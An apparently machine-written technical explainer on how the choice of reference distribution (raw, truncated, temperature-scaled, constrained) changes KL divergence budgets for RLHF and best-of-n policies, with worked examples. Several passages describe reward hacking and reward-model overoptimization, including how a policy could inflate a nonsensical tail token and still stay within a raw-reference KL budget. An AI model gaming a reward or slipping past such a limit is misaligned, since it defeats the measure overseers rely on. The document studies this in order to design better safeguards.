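# Choosing the reference distribution for a divergence budget on language model outputs

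## What a divergence budget counts, and how a language model's outputs are produced

A divergence budget is an upper limit on how far a language model's outputs may move from a fixed distribution over outputs, called the reference distribution. Developers set such limits when they train a model to score highly on a reward, or when they sample several responses from it and keep the best one. The budget applies to the distribution that results from this training or selection, called the policy. The policy's divergence from the reference is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. It is usually measured as a KL divergence (defined below) in bits or nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits.

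The practice grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect human judgements about which of two responses is better, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) writes the last step as a constrained problem, which is to find the policy with the highest average reward among all policies whose KL divergence from the reference, averaged over prompts, is at most Δ. Δ is the divergence budget. Many training recipes penalize the divergence instead of capping it, but the best policy has the same form either way. Its probability for each response is the reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/λ), then renormalized. Under the hard cap, λ is set so that the divergence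 equals Δ.

The divergence is averaged over prompts, so a policy that matches the reference on 99 prompts out of 100 and diverges from it by 100 bits on the other has an average divergence of 1 bit.

Theoretical work usually leaves the reference distribution unspecified, writing it as π_ref, because the proofs hold for a wide range of distributions. But a served language model has several distributions that could be the reference. The same policy has a different divergence from each of them, and for some the divergence is infinite.

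### From logits to a served token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(v) = exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

The raw distribution is the model's output distribution with nothing altered. Suppose that every response is one token long, and that after some prompt a base model gives the tokens A, B, C and D raw probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05.

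The serving engine, which is the software that runs a model for its users, rarely samples from those probabilities without changing them first. The documentation for vLLM, an open-source engine, lists its sampler's steps in order, and the source code shows one more step, the grammar mask, just before the sampler starts.

| Order | Operation | Distribution at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model computes logits | Raw distribution |
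| 2 | Grammar mask, if the user asked for structured output | Raw distribution without the tokens that the grammar forbids here |
| 3 | Whitelist of allowed tokens, banned words, minimum length, logit bias | Masked and shifted |
| 4 | Repetition, frequency and presence penalties | Dependent on which tokens have already appeared |
| 5 | Temperature | Temperature-scaled distribution, if steps 2 to 4 are idle |
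| 6 | Min-p, then top-k and top-p | Deployed sampler |
| 7 | Random draw | One token |

A mask sets the logit of a forbidden token to minus infinity, so that softmax gives it probability zero. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes this operation in the version of vLLM for its own chips. Temperature divides every logit by a number T, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and renormalizing. At T = 0.5, the example probabilities become 0.685, 0.247, 0.062 and 0.007, so the most probable token gains probability and the others lose it. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most probable token approaches 1, and below a tiny threshold vLLM picks that token without a random draw.

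Truncation, in step 6, sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) gives the common rules in one notation. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and min-p keeps every token with at least a stated fraction of the most probable token's probability. The sampler then divides each kept token's probability by the kept mass, which is the total probability of the kept tokens before the cut, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. With top-p at 0.9, tokens A and B add up to only 0.80, so C is also kept, the kept mass is 0.95, and D is removed.

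The order of the steps changes the result. If temperature 0.5 comes first, as in this engine, A and B together have 0.93 of the probability, so top-p 0.9 removes both C and D. An engine that truncated first and then applied temperature would keep C. "Temperature 0.5, top-p 0.9" therefore identifies a reference distribution only if the order is also specified.

The log-probabilities that vLLM returns by default come from the model's raw output, before temperature or penalties, so they do not describe the distribution that produced the token. A setting makes vLLM return the processed values instead. For structured output, even the default values seem to include the grammar mask, because in vLLM's source code the mask changes the logits before the sampler receives them, and the sampler computes its raw log-probabilities from those logits.

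The constrained reference is a candidate that does not appear in the chain. It is the raw distribution conditioned on the whole output meeting some requirement, such as being valid code or never mentioning a certain name. Masks generally produce a different distribution, because they are applied token by token, before the rest of the response is known. The four-token example is an exception because each response is one token long. Deleting A and renormalizing gives the base model conditioned on "not A", with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 for B, C and D.

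### KL divergence and the support

The KL divergence of a policy P from a reference R, in bits, is

KL(P‖R) = Σ P(y) · log₂( P(y) / R(y) )

with the sum running over all outputs y. In words: draw outputs from the policy, take the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference's, and average. One can read each log-ratio as evidence. An output with a ratio of 8 gives an observer 3 bits of reason to think that the policy wrote it rather than the reference, and KL is the average weight of such evidence per output. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

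Now let training turn the base model into a policy that gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0, 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

| Token | Base | Trained policy | Ratio | Log₂ of ratio | Contribution to KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −∞ | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.90 | 3.0 | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.6 | −0.74 | −0.07 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.2 | −2.32 | −0.02 |

The contributions add up to 1.34 bits. Token A, which the base model produced half the time, contributes nothing because the policy never samples it. Removing A increases the divergence only because its probability has to move to another token, in this case B.

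With KL in this direction, a policy can drop behaviours and keep the divergence finite, but it cannot add any that the reference lacks. The support of a distribution is the set of outputs with probability above zero. If the policy ever produces an output outside the reference's support, the ratio has zero in the denominator, so its logarithm is infinite and stays infinite when multiplied by any weight above zero. In the evidence reading, the divergence is infinite because a single such output proves that the reference did not produce it.

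Against the four candidate references, the trained policy measures as follows.

| Reference | A | B | C | D | KL of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw distribution | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.34 bits |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.685 | 0.247 | 0.062 | 0.007 | 1.74 bits |
| Top-p 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0 | infinite |
| Base conditioned on "not A" | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.34 bits |

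Under a budget of 1.5 bits, this policy would pass against the first and last references and fail against the other two. The infinite entry is odd because it comes entirely from D, a token that training made five times rarer than in the raw distribution.

### The worst case and the whole sequence

Because KL is an average, it can be small even when a rare output becomes far more common. If a policy raises one output's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand and keeps the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, the KL divergence is less than 0.01 bits. The max-divergence is almost 10 bits, because it is the logarithm of the largest ratio of policy probability to reference probability over all outputs. In the running example, the largest ratio against the raw distribution is 3.0, for token B, so the max-divergence is 1.58 bits, not much above the KL of 1.34 bits. Max-divergence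 is never smaller than KL, and both are infinite when the policy gives positive probability to an output that has zero probability under the reference.

Real responses are hundreds of tokens long. The probability of a response is the product of the conditional probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the KL divergence over whole responses equals the sum of the per-token KL divergences at all positions, each averaged over the preceding text that the policy generates (the chain rule). A policy that made the running example's shift at every position of a 100-token response would use 134 bits of the divergence budget. If a truncated reference assigns zero probability to even one token that the policy might produce, at any position it might reach, the divergence over whole responses is infinite.

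Anyone setting a budget therefore has to state whether it applies per token or per response. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) steered a frozen model with a per-token penalty but reported divergence over whole responses. They note that this comparison favoured the rival methods, which optimize the whole-response trade-off directly.

### Best-of-n as a yardstick

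Few people have a feeling for what 1.34 bits of optimization amounts to. Best-of-n sampling supplies a scale. It draws n independent responses from the reference, scores them with a reward, and keeps the highest. The KL divergence of the resulting policy from the reference is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n nats.

The formula can be derived by giving each response a rank u, the share of reference responses that score no higher. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the highest of n draws, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the average log-ratio is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n under this density. Mroueh proves the bound in a similar way, using exponential variables instead of uniform ones.

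For n = 16, the bound is 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits. It is 0.28 bits for best-of-2, 5.2 bits for best-of-100 and 8.5 bits for best-of-1,000. When n is large, each doubling of n raises the bound by about one bit. A drift of 0.01 bits per token, too slight to notice at any one position, adds up to 10 bits over a 1,000-token response.

Earlier papers used the formula as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) disproved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* with a simple counterexample. Suppose the reference produces 0 or 1 with equal probability and the reward favours 1. As n grows, the formula's value increases without limit, but the selected policy's divergence never exceeds one bit, the divergence of always answering 1. The same thing happens with four tokens. If the reward ranks B first, then C, D and A, best-of-16 from the raw distribution has a divergence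 of 1.71 bits, not the 2.65 the formula gives, and no n can raise it above 1.74, the divergence of always answering B.

The formula overshoots because the same response can be drawn more than once, which is rare for long free-form text. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single response has probability above δ, the overshoot is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. With n = 16 and no response more likely than one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. The error can be large for short or heavily constrained outputs, and Beirami and colleagues offer an estimator that corrects for it using the reference probability of the selected response.

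The chain rule extends the best-of-K figure to text selected block by block. Mudgal and colleagues draw K candidate blocks of M tokens, keep the best one, and continue from there. They bound the total divergence by the best-of-K figure times the number of blocks, so choosing the best of 4 at each of five blocks adds at most 4.6 bits of divergence. They report reaching the same reward as ordinary best-of-K with up to ten times fewer candidates.

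The max-divergence of best-of-n sampling is at most log n. A response can be selected only if at least one of the n draws produced it, and the chance of that is at most n times its reference probability. The ratio of the two probabilities therefore can't exceed n, which limits best-of-16 to 4 bits. Mroueh's bounds for the Rényi divergences, a family that runs from KL towards max-divergence, also tend to log n.

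On this scale, the trained policy's divergence from the raw distribution is about that of best-of-5 or best-of-6 (at most 1.17 and 1.38 bits). Its divergence is about that of best-of-8 when the reference is temperature 0.5, and slightly more than that of best-of-2 when the reference is "not A". The policy is the same set of four probabilities in every case. With so few outputs, the comparison only converts units, for the reason given in the coin example, but it shows how much the result depends on the choice of reference.

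### Two jobs for one number

Some people want the budget to measure how much selection someone has applied, because they care how much that selection could have raised the reward. Mroueh shows that if the reward's tails under the reference are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with spread σ, then no policy, however it is trained, can raise the average reward by more than σ·√(2·KL), with KL in nats. Best-of-16 sampling has a KL of at most 1.84 nats, which gives a limit of 1.92σ. For a normally distributed reward, the best of 16 draws actually gains about 1.77σ, close to the limit. The reference affects both the KL and σ. If it already concentrates on a few similar responses, their rewards may vary little, which limits the possible gain.

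The right reference for this job is the distribution that the candidates were drawn from, because the best-of-n formula holds only against that distribution. If an engine draws 16 candidates at temperature 0.5 and an auditor computes the divergence from the raw distribution, the result includes the effect of the temperature as well as the selection, and it can exceed the formula's 2.65 bits.

A divergence budget also limits how far behaviour can depart from something that people already trust. Beirami and colleagues want a small KL because it implies that the policy largely keeps the reference's capabilities. Mudgal and colleagues use KL as a proxy for both lost capability and over-optimization, where the reward model's score keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving. They kept KL below 10 nats because earlier work had found clear overfitting beyond that. That figure measures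 divergence from their base policy, so other developers have no basis for applying it to a truncated or constrained reference.

A budget used this way is only as good as its reference. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) describes the reference policy as a safeguard against drifting from human-aligned behaviour and credits the KL penalty with helping to prevent reward hacking. It also says that RLHF with this penalty still lets unsafe responses through, so it adds a separate limit on a harm score. The limit applies to the average over responses rather than to each one, because it argues that a worst-case rule would make the optimization brittle. Choosing between KL and max-divergence is also a choice between an average and a worst-case limit. The average is easier to train against, but a cap on the largest ratio also covers rare outputs. Under a cap of 4 bits, a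 harmful response with a probability of one in a million under the reference can have a probability of at most 16 in a million under the policy.

A suitable reference for this purpose is the distribution whose outputs have been observed in use. For a company that has watched its deployed sampler for a year, that may well be the deployed sampler, even if its training team draws candidates from the raw distribution. Token D makes the policy's divergence from the top-p 0.9 sampler infinite. As a measurement of selection, this shows only that the policy did not arise by selecting among that sampler's outputs. As a limit, it is informative because no user can have received D after this prompt during a year under those settings, so nobody has seen what happens when one does.

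## Measuring against the raw temperature-one distribution

The exponential of any finite logit is positive, so the raw distribution gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, and its support contains every response the model could write. Any policy's KL divergence from the raw distribution is therefore finite. For example, if the highest and lowest logits at a position are 30 apart and the vocabulary has 151,000 tokens, the least likely token has a probability of at least e⁻³⁰/151,000, so a policy that always picked it would diverge by at most about 60 bits at that position.

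Only the base model, sampled at temperature one with no tokens removed, has a divergence of zero. Top-p, top-k, min-p, greedy decoding and any temperature other than one change the output distribution, so they add to the divergence even if nobody has trained the model further or ranked its responses.

### What truncation costs

Truncation makes every surviving token more probable by the same factor, 1/Z, where Z is the kept mass. KL is the average log-ratio, and the average of a constant is that constant:

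KL(truncated‖raw) = log₂(1/Z) = −log₂ Z

In the running example, top-p 0.9 keeps 0.95 of the probability mass, which uses 0.074 bits of the divergence budget. The max-divergence is also 0.074 bits, since the ratio of truncated to raw probability is the same for every kept token.

Top-p guarantees a kept mass of at least p, so it also limits the cost.

| Setting | Most it can cost per token | Most it can cost over 1,000 tokens |
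|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.99 | 0.0145 bits | 14.5 bits |
| Top-p 0.95 | 0.074 bits | 74 bits |
| Top-p 0.9 | 0.152 bits | 152 bits |
| Top-p 0.8 | 0.322 bits | 322 bits |

Top-k gives no such guarantee. If the model spread its probability evenly over 151,000 tokens, top-k 20 would keep 0.013% of it and add 12.9 bits of divergence for a single token. Min-p also has no fixed minimum for the share of probability it keeps.

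The last column follows from the chain rule, which sums −log₂ Z over positions and averages over text that the truncated sampler generates. Actual divergences are usually well below these limits, because at most positions a few tokens hold most of the probability. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, report a mean kept mass of 0.99 for a two-billion-parameter model, which they trained while sampling with top-k 20 followed by top-p 0.95. A kept mass of 0.99 gives a divergence of 0.0145 bits per token, or 14.5 bits over 1,000 tokens.

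That figure is approximate, because a mean that rounds to 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, which puts the divergence over 1,000 tokens between about 7 and 22 bits. The average of −log Z is also never smaller than −log of the average Z, so a few positions with low kept mass raise the total above the estimate from the mean. Top-p 0.95 alone would keep at least 95% of the probability at every position, which would limit this increase to less than half a bit. But top-k was applied first, and where the model is very unsure, the top 20 tokens can hold much less than 95% of the probability, so the increase can be larger.

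Even the low end is far above the divergence of best-of-16, which is at most 2.65 bits. To reach 14.5 bits by selection, a developer would have to pick the best of about 63,000 responses. A divergence of 14.5 bits is 10.05 nats, slightly more than the limit of 10 nats that Mudgal and colleagues set for their experiments. Ordinary truncation alone could use up that whole budget in one 1,000-token response from a base model never trained against any reward.

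If the kept mass were exactly 0.99 at every step, a raw response of 1,000 tokens would contain, on average, ten tokens that truncation would have removed. Developers truncate to avoid such tokens. The chance that a raw response contains none is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, and the 14.5 bits are the base-2 logarithm of 23,000.

The divergence caused by truncation is easy to measure, so there is no need to rely on a rounded average. At temperature one, a sampled token's log-probability after truncation minus its raw log-probability equals −log Z, where Z is the total raw probability of the tokens kept at that step. Summing these differences over each response and averaging over many responses estimates the total divergence per response.

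Truncating a trained policy can raise its divergence from the raw distribution by more than the policy's kept mass accounts for. In the running example, the trained policy gives B a probability of 0.90, so top-p 0.9 keeps only B, and the divergence rises from 1.34 to 1.74 bits. The kept mass accounts for 0.15 of the extra 0.40 bits. The rest comes from removing C and D, whose negative log-ratios had been lowering the average. Under a budget of 1.5 bits, the same weights would pass with raw sampling but fail with top-p 0.9.

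### Greedy decoding

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step. The policy gives that token a probability of 1, so the divergence at each step is −log₂ of the token's raw probability, called its surprisal. The divergence over a whole response is the sum of these surprisals. In the running example, greedy decoding always answers A and has a divergence of 1 bit, three quarters of the trained policy's divergence.

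The divergence of a greedy step is the surprisal of the top token. It can't exceed the entropy of the raw distribution, because entropy is the average surprisal over all tokens and the top token has the lowest. Before training, Wang and colleagues' model had an entropy of about 0.30 nats (0.43 bits) per token on responses it had sampled itself. Greedy choices at those positions would therefore add at most about 430 bits of divergence per 1,000 tokens. The divergence of a full greedy response may be much lower, since greedy decoding continues from its own text, where the model may be more confident.

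Most of the divergence comes from a minority of positions. In a larger, nine-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues found that the top token alone passed the 0.95 threshold at 60% of positions. Greedy and truncated sampling both choose the top token at these positions, so each diverges from the raw distribution by less than 0.074 bits.

### Are these bits optimization pressure?

The calculations above involve no reward, but the literature often treats KL as a measure of how hard someone has optimized. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) describe a KL budget as a limit on "optimization pressure". In their model, each response has a reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the base policy chooses among responses without information about their rewards. They arrive at Mroueh's ceiling of σ·√(2K)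 on the gain in average reward, where K is the divergence in nats.

Truncating the base policy uses no information about the rewards either, so the gain in this model is zero. At 10.05 nats, the ceiling on the gain is about 4.5σ. The bound still holds, but it is too loose to be of much use for a policy whose divergence comes from truncation.

Outside the model, probability and reward are related, so decoding settings can raise or lower the average reward. Suppose the reward in the running example is 3 for B, 2 for C, 1 for D and 0 for A.

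| Policy | KL from the raw distribution | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sampling | 0 | 1.25 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 0.074 bits | 1.26 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 bit | 0 |
| Trained policy | 1.34 bits | 2.89 |

Greedy decoding has most of the trained policy's divergence and the worst possible reward.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) raised this problem about training methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They point out that a policy can change in directions unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without raising any score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot and add little KL. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so they advise against using KL to compare how much different methods optimize. Truncation is an even clearer example because it increases KL without optimizing anything.

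Choosing a sampler involves a small amount of optimization if someone tunes it by its reward. If a developer tries ten settings and keeps the one that scores best, the chosen sampler's divergence from an even mixture of the ten is at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits per response, however far all ten are from the raw distribution.

For any policy that stays inside a truncated sampler's support, the two kinds of bits separate exactly:

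KL(policy‖raw) = KL(policy‖truncated) + average of −log₂ Z, summed over positions

The divergence is averaged over text that the policy generates. Suppose a developer draws 16 responses of 1,000 tokens from a truncated sampler that keeps 0.99 of the probability mass at every step, then selects the best response. The total divergence is at most about 17 bits, of which selection contributes at most 2.65. If the developer reports only the total, readers can't see selection's contribution, which is the number most of them want.

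The truncation bits do matter if the budget is meant to limit departures from behaviour that people have already checked. Suppose evaluators tested a model with raw sampling and the company serves it with truncation. At a kept mass of 0.99 per step, every 1,000-token response that survives truncation becomes 23,000 times more probable. A harmful response of this kind with a probability of one in a billion in testing would have a probability of about 1 in 43,000 in deployment. Although no reward caused the change, the evaluators' results are weaker evidence about the deployed model than they appear.

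### The unreliable tail

The positive probabilities that keep the divergence finite also create this reference's main weakness. N-gram models, an older kind of language model, show why. They estimate a word's probability by counting how often it followed the preceding few words in the training text. Most combinations never occur there, so they would get zero probability, and a single one in new text would make the model's measured error infinite. Developers avoid this by smoothing, which gives every word a little probability regardless of the counts.

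Smoothing improves the error measure but makes the samples worse. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) reports that unsmoothed n-gram models generate locally coherent text, while models smoothed with a uniform distribution generate nonsense. Once the sampler picks a word that never followed the preceding ones in training, more bad draws tend to follow, because the next prediction depends on a history absent from the training data and has only poorly estimated smoothing probabilities to rely on. Neural models have no counts, but softmax has a similar effect because it gives every token some probability, even one that could never sensibly come next. The paper treats truncation in modern models as a way of undoing this smoothing.

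Li and colleagues cite separate work which found that low-probability tokens tend to go with high epistemic uncertainty, meaning that the model lacks knowledge rather than having several equally good continuations. Their own results with a half-billion-parameter model are consistent with this. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a majority vote over eight responses was right 31.6% of the time with sampling at temperature one, 38.7% with combined top-k and top-p truncation, and 41.3% with temperature 0.6, which also makes unlikely tokens rarer. This evidence comes from one small model on tasks with a single correct answer, where stray tokens do the most harm.

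An unreliable tail matters for a divergence budget because the log-ratio has the raw probability in its denominator. If the model gives a nonsensical token a hundred times more probability than it should, the log-ratio is 6.6 bits too low when a policy produces that token. The log-ratio is also finite for tokens that should be impossible.

Suppose D in the running example is such a token, and the reward model mistakenly scores it highly. A policy that outputs D half the time and otherwise keeps the base model's proportions has a divergence of only 1.20 bits. That is less than the trained policy's 1.34 bits and within a budget of 1.5 bits, even though D has become ten times as common.

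KL can even be larger for removing bad tokens than for doubling their probability. Suppose the tail holds 1% of the raw probability at every position. Removing it gives a KL of 14.5 bits per 1,000 tokens, as before. Doubling it to 2% gives only 5.6 bits, because the remaining tokens become slightly less probable and their negative log-ratios offset most of the tail's contribution. A budget of 10 bits per 1,000 tokens would therefore allow a policy to double the tail but not to remove it.

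A limit on the max-divergence at each token reverses that ranking, because removing the tail has a per-token max-divergence of 0.0145 bits, while doubling it has one of 1 bit. A cap of 2 bits would let D rise from 0.05 to at most 0.20 and would still allow the trained policy, whose max-divergence is 1.58 bits. So a developer who wants to keep the raw reference can guard against this kind of gaming by adding a per-token cap to the KL budget. The cap can't correct the raw probabilities, however, and a token that starts out ten times too common could still become more common.

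Reward training can push a policy towards the tail. Gao and colleagues argue that the reward model fails mainly when optimization moves responses away from the kind it was trained on, and they expect this to explain most of the eventual decline in real quality. Strange tokens are rare in a reward model's training data, so its scores for them are likely to be among the least reliable.

### How overoptimization studies report KL

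Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for pairs of responses, then optimized a policy against the proxies, whose errors it could exploit. They plotted the gold score against the KL divergence from the initial policy, so the reference was a GPT-3 model already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, regardless of how it was sampled.

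The gold score followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of KL and α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at a KL of α²/4β², which a developer could adopt as a budget. The largest experiment went up to best-of-60,000, a KL of about 10 nats. An untrained model serving 1,000-token responses with a kept mass of 0.99 would also have a KL of about 10 nats.

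The paper's method section gives no temperature or truncation setting. The reference distribution for its best-of-n figures is therefore unclear, because it depends on how the candidates were sampled.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also measures KL between the initial and optimized policies, but for methods that train a policy on preference data without a separate reward model. It replaces the gold score with win rates judged by GPT-4. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL.

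Aouad and colleagues are more explicit about sampling. They drew the responses in their training data from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at temperature 1, with top-p at 1 and no top-k restriction, so the reference policy for that data is the raw distribution, apart from a cap of 1,024 tokens. They calculate KL in two ways, using pools of 8,192 sampled responses per test prompt. For best-of-n they use the usual formula, which gives 8.0 nats at n = 8,192. For a policy that favours high-reward responses more gradually, they weight each response in the pool and compute the divergence of the weights from a uniform distribution, which can't exceed 9.0 nats. Neither calculation uses the model's own log-probabilities, so readers couldn't tell from either figure whether the sampler had truncated the responses.

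Disclosure is also incomplete in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, a neighbouring field. Wang and colleagues surveyed 105 technical reports, papers and public recipes, and 50 did not disclose the sampler used in training.

The omission can make a budget hard to transfer. Aouad and colleagues find that the achievable reward grows with the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of human or simulated comparisons behind the reward model. In their experiments with M from 600 to 300,000, a curve in √log M explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. Plain log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. They recommend a KL budget that grows in proportion to log(pM), where p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. This scaling rule fixes the budget only roughly,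 but for 300,000 comparisons and p = 1 it gives about 12.6 nats. If a developer adopted that budget, measured it from the raw distribution, and served 1,000-token responses with a kept mass of 0.99 per token, truncation alone would use about 10 of the 12.6 nats.

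## Measuring against a temperature-scaled distribution

Many deployed models sample at a temperature below one, which makes the temperature-scaled distribution an obvious candidate for the reference. In symbols, its probability for an output y is

R_T(y) = p(y)^(1/T) / S_T, where S_T = Σᵤ p(u)^(1/T)

Putting this into the definition of KL divergence splits it into three terms:

KL(P‖R_T) = −H(P) + CE(P, p)/T + log₂ S_T

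H(P) is the policy's entropy. CE(P, p) is its cross-entropy to the raw distribution, meaning the average surprisal of the policy's outputs under the raw probabilities. The last term depends only on the base model and T, so it is the same for every policy.

The trained policy in the running example has an entropy of 0.516 bits and a cross-entropy of 1.853 bits. At T = 1 the last term is zero, so the divergence is 1.853 − 0.516, or 1.34 bits. At T = 0.5 the cross-entropy is doubled, S is 0.365, and its logarithm is −1.454. The divergence is then −0.516 + 3.706 − 1.454, or 1.74 bits.

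### Which policies become cheaper

Lowering T from 1 to 0.5 therefore changes any policy's divergence by its cross-entropy minus 1.454 bits. Divergence falls for policies that mostly produce likely outputs, because their cross-entropy is below 1.454 bits, and rises for those above it. For a policy that always gives the same answer, divergence falls only if that answer's raw probability exceeds 0.365, which is true only of A.

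The table adds two policies from the discussion of the raw distribution: greedy decoding, which always answers A, and the policy that produces the nonsensical token D half the time. All divergences are in bits.

| T of the reference | Trained policy | Always A | D half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (all four tokens equally likely) | 1.48 | 2.00 | 0.28 |
| 1.5 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| 1 (raw distribution) | 1.34 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
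| 0.5 | 1.74 | 0.55 | 2.66 |
| 0.25 | 3.08 | 0.19 | 6.13 |
| 0.1 | 8.02 | 0.01 | 17.44 |

The policy that favours D fits within a budget of 1.5 bits against the raw distribution but far exceeds it at T = 0.5. A temperature below one thus gives some protection against the unreliable tail. However, it penalises a good, unusual answer as heavily as a nonsensical token of the same probability. The trained policy also exceeds the budget at T = 0.5, even though it only shifts probability towards B, which the base model already produced 30% of the time.

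Changing the reference also changes which sampling setting has zero divergence. In the running example, sampling at temperature 0.5 diverges from the raw distribution by 0.14 bits, while raw sampling diverges from the temperature-0.5 distribution by 0.19 bits. If every position looked like this one, the totals over 1,000 tokens would be 142 and 194 bits. The choice of reference therefore determines whether the temperature setting or the unmodified base model uses up the budget.

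As T approaches zero, the reference puts all its probability on A. A policy's divergence then grows roughly as 1/T times the gap between its average surprisal and A's, so even a slight departure from A eventually exceeds any finite budget. A policy that answers A 99% of the time and B otherwise diverges by 0.66 bits at T = 0.01 and by 7.3 bits at T = 0.001. At T = 0 the divergence is infinite. If a company serves its model with greedy decoding and uses that sampler as its reference, only greedy decoding can meet the budget, however large the company sets it.

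### Tempering tokens and tempering whole responses

So far every response has been one token long. For longer responses, "temperature 0.5" can mean two different distributions. A serving engine produces the first by applying the temperature to the next-token distribution at each step. The second comes from raising the probability of each complete response to the power 1/T and renormalizing over all responses. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call the second the power distribution and prove that low-temperature sampling does not produce it.

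Suppose a response starts with X (probability 0.40) or Y (0.60). After X only one continuation is possible. After Y there are three, all equally likely, so each complete response that starts with Y has a probability of 0.20.

| Response | Raw | Each token at T = 0.5 | Whole response at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and its only continuation | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Y and one of its three continuations | 0.20 each | 0.23 each | 0.14 each |

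Tempering each token makes the most likely response rarer, because Y is more probable than X at the first step and tempering that step doesn't account for the later three-way split of Y's probability. Tempering whole responses makes the same response more common. A policy that always gives the X response has a divergence of 1.70 bits from the token-level reference and 0.81 bits from the sequence-level one, compared with 1.32 bits from the raw distribution. As T approaches 0, the divergence from the token-level reference goes to infinity because that reference stops producing X, while the divergence from the sequence-level reference goes to zero because it produces only X.

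*The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski, 2026) gives the correction that token-level temperature omits. Sampling from the power distribution one token at a time requires multiplying each token's tempered weight by a factor, which is the sum of the probabilities of all possible continuations, each raised to the power 1/T. In the example, this factor is 1 for X and 1/3 for Y. If the factor is the same for every candidate token, the two kinds of temperature agree. The paper also bounds their disagreement when the factor varies slightly, but the bound adds up over positions. If the logarithm of the factor varies by 0.01 between tokens at each of 1,000 positions, the bound on the total variation distance is about 5, which is uninformative because that distance can't exceed 1.

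The difference at low temperature disappears in one common case, when a single response has more than half of the total probability. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block et al., 2024) proves that greedy decoding then finds that response. If the most likely response has less than half, greedy decoding can miss it, as it does here by starting with Y.

The token-level version is much easier for an auditor to use. Its normalizer is a sum over the vocabulary, so the auditor can compute it from the logits at each position and then add up the per-token divergences using the chain rule. The sequence-level normalizer is a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible to compute, and estimates from samples are likely to miss the few unusually probable responses that dominate it. The normalizer cancels when comparing two policies on the same prompt, so an auditor could still determine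 which is further from the power distribution and by how much.

### Is sharpening optimization?

A tempered reference with T below one lets a policy concentrate on outputs that are already likely under the base model, which researchers call sharpening. People disagree about whether sharpening counts as optimization, and therefore about whether it should use up any of the divergence budget.

Temperature scaling is mathematically a form of optimization. *Characterizing Tradeoffs in Language Model Decoding with Informational Interpretations* (Chang, Cohen and Sung, 2023) shows that temperature sampling at each step is the best trade-off between staying close to the raw distribution and choosing tokens with low surprisal. The trade-off ranges from considering only closeness at T = 1 to considering only surprisal at T = 0. Huang and colleagues show a corresponding result for whole responses. If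 a developer runs RLHF with the base model's own log-probability as the reward and a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy is the raw distribution raised to the power 1 + 1/β and normalized. With β = 1, this is the power distribution at T = 0.5. Measuring divergence from a sequence-level reference at the matching temperature would therefore count none of the optimization from an entire reinforcement learning run that used this reward.

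The argument for not counting sharpening against the divergence budget is that it adds no outside information. It uses no reward model, so there are no reward-model errors to exploit. Huang and colleagues describe sharpening as bringing out knowledge that the model has but rarely expresses, since self-training can't create information. In the running example, tempering to 0.5 lowers the average reward from 1.25 to 0.87, and greedy decoding lowers it too.

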